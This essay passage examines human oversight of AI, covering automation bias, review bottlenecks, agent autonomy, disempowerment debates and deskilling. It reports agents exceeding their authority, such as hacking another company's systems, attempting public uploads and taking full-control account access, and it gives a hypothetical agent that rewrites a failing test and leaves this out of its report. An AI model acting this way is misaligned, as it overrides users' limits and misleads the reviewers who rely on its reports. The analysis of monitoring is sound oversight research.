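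The consultants chose their own way of working, so the study doesn't show that working as a centaur made anyone more accurate. Better analysts may have needed less help. The study also had only about 34 centaurs. To test whether the style affects accuracy, researchers would have to assign styles at random and check that people stuck to them. The claims about skills are weaker still, since each person did only one task.

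GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a better model could easily change the accuracy ranking. If the AI chose the right brand more often than the consultants did, the self-automators might be the most accurate group, even though they would still have decided the least.

### Override rates and review times

Outside experiments, nobody plants errors, so people often judge whether reviewers are really deciding by how many recommendations they override. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Job centre clerks could change the profile, but in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Clerks had little time for each person, and some feared trouble with their supervisors.

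A 1% override rate suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. If the software was wrong in only 1% of cases, clerks who changed 1% of profiles could have corrected every error, or missed every error and changed only profiles that were right. If the software's error rate is known, the override rate limits the share of errors that the clerks can have corrected. If they override a share *r* of all cases and the software gets a share *e* wrong, they correct at most *r*/*e* of the errors. With *r* at 1%, they corrected at most a fifth of the errors if the software was wrong in 5% of cases, and at most a twentieth if it was wrong in 20%. For a social category like these profiles, it isn't clear how anyone would measure *e*.

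High override rates are just as hard to interpret. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings from prescribing software. The doctors may have been ignoring real dangers, but the software may also have been warning them frequently about harmless prescriptions.

Candelon and colleagues point out that acceptance rates can also hide the difference between a cyborg who improves an answer over many exchanges before accepting it and a self-automator who accepts the first version.

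Review times can be more revealing. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims when the test or treatment wasn't on its approved list for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and the software was fairly simple by current standards. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have reviewed most of these claims individually, whether or not the refusals were correct. Longer times prove less, because a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

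### When people reject good advice

People who have the final say also ignore advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that ChatGPT barely improved doctors' scores. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the chatbot didn't significantly change how long they spent on a case (519 seconds with it and 565 without). But the chatbot may have given the doctors worse answers than it gave the researchers, so the doctors didn't necessarily reject good ones.

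*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, gives more direct evidence because the study's radiologists did see the AI's predictions. On average, they gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading of the image. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that members of the public often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less, which made their forecasts less accurate. Shaw and Nave also cite earlier research in which people often stopped using an algorithm after they saw it make a mistake.

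False marks didn't mislead the very experienced readers of brain scans, but people who resist bad advice may also resist good advice.

People may also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. Many breast screening programmes have two readers check each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

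Some of the best field evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault meant that some of the scores they saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

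## What happens to human direction when AI agents do long tasks?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had only one score to check for each report. An AI agent gives people much more to check because it carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

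A person can't sensibly approve every step of a long task, so they set the goal, approve some of the actions, and review the result.

### One software change from start to finish

Suppose a lender sometimes sends customers the same refusal letter twice, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent takes 200 steps and then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague can review before anyone merges it.

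| Stage | What people see | Choices that no person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The engineer types "stop sending duplicate refusal letters" | The agent takes "duplicate" to mean two letters to one customer on one day |
| Investigating | A short summary of the cause | The agent reads 30 files out of several hundred and drops another possible cause |
| Planning | A five-line plan, which the engineer approves | The agent considers repairing the mail program but proposes only a filter that discards the second letter |
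| Acting | Requests to run a few commands | A test fails because it expects two letters for two refused loans, so the agent rewrites the test |
| Reviewing | 300 changed lines and a message that all tests pass | The agent leaves the rewritten test out of its message |

After the change, a customer who applies for a car loan and a credit card on the same day and is refused both receives only one letter, so she may never learn about the other refusal. The engineer set the goal and could have stopped the agent at any time, and her colleague had the final say over the merge. But the agent decided near the start what counts as a duplicate, which was the choice that mattered to customers.

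The engineer could have prevented this with one more sentence in her request, and the reviewer could have found the rewritten test among the 300 lines. Human programmers also make choices like this without telling anyone, but then at least one person at the lender knows about them.

Longer tasks leave more room for such choices. If each step has a chance *q* of including a choice that the engineer would have rejected, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is:

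1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.5%, this is about 10% for a 20-step task and 63% for a 200-step task. The formula treats the steps as independent and doesn't account for mistakes the agent later corrects, so it only illustrates how quickly the risk grows.

### Approving, interrupting and letting the agent run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. When Claude presents a plan, however, they reject it 39% of the time.

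Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, which looks like automation bias. Repetition seems to make the bias worse, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

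Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks the ones it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Still, the gap is so large that a better experiment would probably shrink it but not reverse it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, since users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

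Many users had already stopped approving each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. Blockchain News, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop").

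More interruptions could mean that experienced users watch more effectively, that they set harder tasks, or that agents running unattended go wrong more often. The study included no planted errors, so nobody knows what share of the mistakes users caught.

According to The Decoder, 5% of people's interruptions of Claude were to change the requirements partway through a task, and another 7% were because people wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude also stopped on its own, and 11% of those stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

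Agents are running for longer between stops. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose over three months from under 25 minutes to more than 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models don't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to leave the agent alone.

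Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when he needs to. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches auto mode off and reads each review himself. He decides how closely to watch based on who a mistake would hurt, which seems more useful than spreading his attention evenly over every command.

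Dropping most individual approvals therefore takes little real control away from people, because they weren't exercising much. It does give Anthropic more influence over which actions count as risky, although users and employers can add their own rules. Auto mode also wouldn't have helped the lender's customers. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and writing a filter that discards the wrong letters is none of these. Only someone who read the plan or the finished code with customers in mind would have noticed the mistake.

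### The review bottleneck

Agents produce a lot of code, and reviewing the finished code takes time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Based on comparisons between developers in the same month, the paper attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to AI.

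The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them increased 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of pull requests, for every 100 that the company handled in early 2025.

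| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no other person looked at grew ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving twice as many without comment.

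Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures would miss many defects. The lender's missing letters would probably be one of them, at least until a customer complained. Because the company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound.

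The problem seems to be concentrated among a few heavy users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

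Volunteer projects may check even less. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Newcomers' work should get more scrutiny, because they are less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

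AI companies have the same bottleneck. By June 2026, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people. Anthropic estimated that reading everything the agents produced could take some teams more than half of the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

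Anthropic compared its situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If agents can do a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Suppose people's part of a project, mostly directing and reviewing, takes 20% of the original time, and agents do the rest ten times as fast. The project then goes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 5. Halving the human time, with the same agents, would raise it to 5.6. A manager who wants more speed therefore has a strong reason to cut human review, and the reason gets stronger as agents improve.

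Some employers instead require a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. This puts a competent person with authority in charge of each merge and makes clear who answers for it, but it doesn't give her more time. If she signs off for eight developers who each submit 44 pull requests a month, she gets about 18 every working day, which take six hours to review at 20 minutes each. She will probably approve many of them without comment, like the reviewers in He and colleagues' study.

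Such a rule would work better if it covered only some changes, such as those that affect payments or letters to customers. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of code that people no longer read.

### What the laboratories say about their own research

AI laboratories use agents heavily to build their next models, and two have published figures on this. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 4, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a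 task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so the 26% figure depends partly on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution.

The claim covers some parts of human primacy better than others. A person who writes the high-level prompt sets the goal, but the AI then frames most of the problem and makes most of the choices along the way. "Supervises" suggests that she can stop the AI, but leaves unclear whether she reads every result or only has the option to. The definition also doesn't specify who is accountable for the outcome.

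Much of the stopping of AI agents at Anthropic is automatic, according to its monitoring figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitoring program screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another checked the agents' records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Employees also supervise their own agents, but a pattern across thousands of agents will reach a person only if the software detects it.

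METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found staff used the models mainly as assistants. Development didn't yet depend on fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that such work could soon matter more. These findings give outside support to Anthropic's claim that people still supervise, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

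OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the broader claim that people choose what to research and which findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This account covers who sets the goal, who chooses among the options and who can stop the work, but not who produces the options or, again, who is accountable.

OpenAI supports the claim with two measurements. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The second is better evidence because it records people steering the agents. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a decision as important as "drop this line of research" takes only a few words.

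OpenAI's researchers could also lose influence over ideas they still formally judge, because the company's agents increasingly monitor experiments and help analyze them. If an agent reports that an idea failed, and a researcher drops it without checking whether the agent set up the experiment properly, she has made the choice in much the same way as the loan officer who applied a cutoff.

People may not keep setting the goals either. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

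### When agents exceed their instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people give the direction, but an agent may go beyond it. In 2026, agents from leading laboratories went beyond what people had authorised, sometimes seriously. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* in The Business Times.

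Anthropic describes a session in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Both instructions were reasonable, but Claude tried to carry them out in ways the users would presumably have refused. Auto mode blocked both actions.

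We can therefore learn what a person wanted from her instructions, but we need other evidence to know what she controlled. The billing request would have been safer if the agent's account had been unable to grant anyone full control. This kind of limit works even when the agent misreads the instruction and nobody is watching.

OpenAI's response to its incidents shows that people there could stop work. In July it temporarily shut down the service its agents used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But managers could stop one project without slowing the research much overall. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power used by models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline.

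### Can human direction last?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI rebelling. Its premise is that economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, organizations that keep slower humans in them will fall behind competitors that use AI. Institutions will then need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

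Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to weaken people's position in others. For instance, a company that no longer depends on its staff can still lobby for laws that suit it, while its former staff have less money and bargaining power to oppose them. Each handover may make sense for the manager who makes it, as cutting review does in the Amdahl example, but together they may produce a result that nobody wanted and nobody can easily reverse.

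Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields because organisations have to rearrange work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work in them.

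They also think control involves much more than having a person approve each action. Audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs can keep a fast system within limits that people set. Companies have a reason to use these controls because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

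He and colleagues' study gives some support to both sides. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, and it took ten months to double, even in very favourable conditions. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that kind of friction. But over the same period, the share of the company's changes reviewed by people fell from nearly nine-tenths to about two-thirds. The official target counted merged pull requests, so it included the extra output but didn't account for the drop in human review.

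Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this company replaced one form of control with another, since automated review rose sharply and the quality measures stayed flat. This reply is fair if people still decide what the automated reviewers look for and check whether they find it. It is weaker if nobody at the company understands the code well enough to do so, and whether anyone does depends partly on whether programmers keep their skills.

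The main disagreement is about competition. Kulveit and colleagues think it will weaken human direction. Narayanan and Kapoor think it also punishes recklessness, and that law can stop companies from gaining by removing safeguards, as it stops banks from undercutting each other by abolishing their audits. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that states compete too, most sharply over the speed of military decisions, and that the governments expected to write such rules may have less and less reason to listen to people.

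Anthropic's behaviour supports the worry about competition. In June 2026 it called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, because a company that paused alone would only change who leads. OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its rivals, which is evidence against the worry, though the pause lasted only two weeks.

Evidence from other industries could settle more of this. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much weaker if companies that kept people closely involved competed successfully with rivals that didn't, or if companies regularly restored human review after finding that they had cut too much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be hard to defend if hospitals, banks and public agencies handed over important decisions within a few years and didn't take them back after serious errors. Software isn't a fair test of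 either view, because its developers adopt AI unusually early, face little regulation and can undo most mistakes.

For now, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that adoption is slow where the work is old and complicated, and Kulveit and colleagues seem right that a company under pressure for output will cut human review first. Who sets the goals will be harder to observe. In 2028, OpenAI could truthfully report that people approve its research priorities even if its automated researcher proposes its own questions and staff approve them as readily as Claude Code users approve commands.

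## Does working with AI erode the skills that oversight needs?

People who review an AI's work mostly learned to judge such work by doing it themselves. A programmer who has repaired many mail programs will probably see why discarding the second letter is the wrong way to stop duplicates. If agents write all her code from now on, she may gradually lose that ability, and someone who starts programming next year may never gain it.

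Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they can't automate, which usually includes taking over when the system fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary work, because something has already gone wrong. Yet the operator gets less practice, because the system does the ordinary work.

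Her example is an operator who has to move a process to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become inexperienced again. He will also find it harder to diagnose a fault, because he can't tell whether the plant is misbehaving or he has misjudged his own last action.

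Operators also need to know a process well to deal with a fault they have never seen. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who used to control processes manually, and that later generations wouldn't have their skills.

Monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to know which of the computer's decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At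 one plant she knew of, managers had to be there on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. That investment would reduce the savings for an employer who bought the system to cut labour costs.

Bainbridge drew on research into process control, and people who review AI decisions may get more practice than the operators she described. A loan officer, for example, still reads files. But reading a file exercises her judgement only if she works out her own answer, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many people don't.

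People often use "deskilling" to cover three processes, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates using terms from the doctors Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol. In the narrow sense, deskilling means that an expert loses a skill. Never-skilling means that a novice doesn't acquire a skill because the AI does the work she would have learned it from. Mis-skilling means that someone learns to make the AI's mistakes. The evidence for each is quite different.

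### Experts who lose a skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. After the introduction, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations without AI from the three months before the introduction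 with 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

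However, the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which might just be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

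The detection rate in examinations with AI is another reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, which was also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, there would be no obvious reason for the rate with AI to be lower too. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors it is compared with have already become worse at working without it.

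Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. A change of habit like this should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but until it is reversed, patients are no better off than if the doctors had lost the ability.

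Later studies have not found the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

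| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

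Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Detection without AI didn't decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those with high detection rates at the start continued to improve in examinations without AI. But the study was not randomised either, and three years of ordinary learning could have masked some loss of skill.

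*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, whose researchers now say it offers hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. It is plausible that experienced doctors who regularly use AI search less carefully when working without it, but nobody has shown that they permanently lose the ability.

Evidence from pilots fits Bainbridge's argument about practice more closely. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, and long-haul pilots would get little landing practice even without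 an autopilot. It therefore shows the effect of too little practice more clearly than the effect of automation.

### Novices who never acquire it

Experiments on learners are more convincing, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a task that required a programming library they didn't know, and let some of them use an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They also didn't finish the task significantly faster.

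The average combines developers who used the assistant in different ways. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that developers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to keep their learning, while those who delegated it did worst. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps those who were struggling delegated more and would have scored badly anyway.

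A school experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied mathematics pupils at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised without AI, another used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third used a version that gave hints and withheld the answers.

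| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. In an earlier version of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints mostly prevented the harm but didn't produce extra learning, even though the pupils who got them solved more than twice as many practice problems.

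A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were working very well. A company that judges trainees by what they produce with AI could make the same mistake. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the gap again with logic puzzles, where people's results with AI systematically overstated how well they did later on their own. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, although weaker participants may have been more likely to ask.

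AI can help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people, where access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

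Most of these results fit the explanation that people learn less when the AI works out the answer for them than when they still have to do it themselves. The best evidence comes from the experiment in Turkey, which assigned the two chatbots at random. The comparisons within groups are weaker evidence because people sorted themselves into the categories being compared.

These experiments lasted hours or weeks, while learning a profession takes years. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) argues that trainee doctors learn by taking on harder cases under supervision, and could lose this experience if an AI keeps supplying the answers. That seems likely for trainees who accept each of the AI's diagnoses, but the colonoscopy studies don't show it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after using AI than before. Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* also cites a retrospective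 study in which trainees who had AI early in their training performed better in later colonoscopies. The AI's marks on the screen may teach trainees what an adenoma looks like, provided that they examine each marked spot themselves.

### Learners who absorb the machine's errors

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* classifies it as mis-skilling when doctors give up a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice from AI. But this shows only that the advice influenced them in that case. To show that they had learned the mistake, researchers would have to test whether the doctors repeated it without the AI.

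In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify images of invented tissue samples. Some volunteers got advice from a supposed AI that repeatedly made the same kind of error. When they later classified samples without advice, they still made that error more often than people who had never seen the advice. The volunteers weren't doctors and had no earlier knowledge of the task that might have protected them, so the result applies better to novices than to experts.

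Mis-skilling, or learning the program's mistakes, could be worse for oversight than forgetting how to judge a case, because the reviewer will confidently agree with the program when it repeats them. A reviewer who has forgotten may at least feel unsure and ask for help.

### Go players who improved

Strong programs can also make experts better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. After programs became stronger than any human, the players made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before.

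Professional Go players got better even though they could easily have come to depend on programs. Some of the improvement could come from memorising moves that the programs recommend, and other changes in training may have contributed.

Go professionals use programs differently from the doctors and loan officers discussed here. They study with a program between games but must play without it, against opponents who will punish mistakes, so they get practice working unaided and clear feedback. A loan officer who sees a score on every file gets neither. Correspondence chess players are closer to her position, because they can use an engine during the game.

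The Go players' example also suggests that an employer could use AI to train reviewers as well as to do the work they review. A later section discusses how to design such practice.

### Which lost skills matter?

People don't need to keep every skill that a machine takes over. Licklider spent hours plotting graphs by hand, and scientists who leave this to a computer can spend that time thinking about the results. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI watches for polyps might spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent,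 working badly or misleading them.

Losing a skill weakens oversight if people need that skill to catch the AI's mistakes, and this varies between parts of the same job. A loan officer can safely forget how to calculate compound interest by hand, because any computer can check the result. But if the bank expects her to catch the program's mistakes, she still needs to recognise a payment history that doesn't fit the applicant's explanation. A programmer can forget a command's exact spelling but still needs to read code and predict how it will affect a customer.

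In the Polish study, detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the AI arrived. The figures therefore don't support the argument that doctors' lost skill doesn't matter if the team finds more disease. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre sets out this argument, along with the reply that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The loss of skill may still have been less serious than it sounds, because the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous ones) found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The study was too small to show any effect on cancer.

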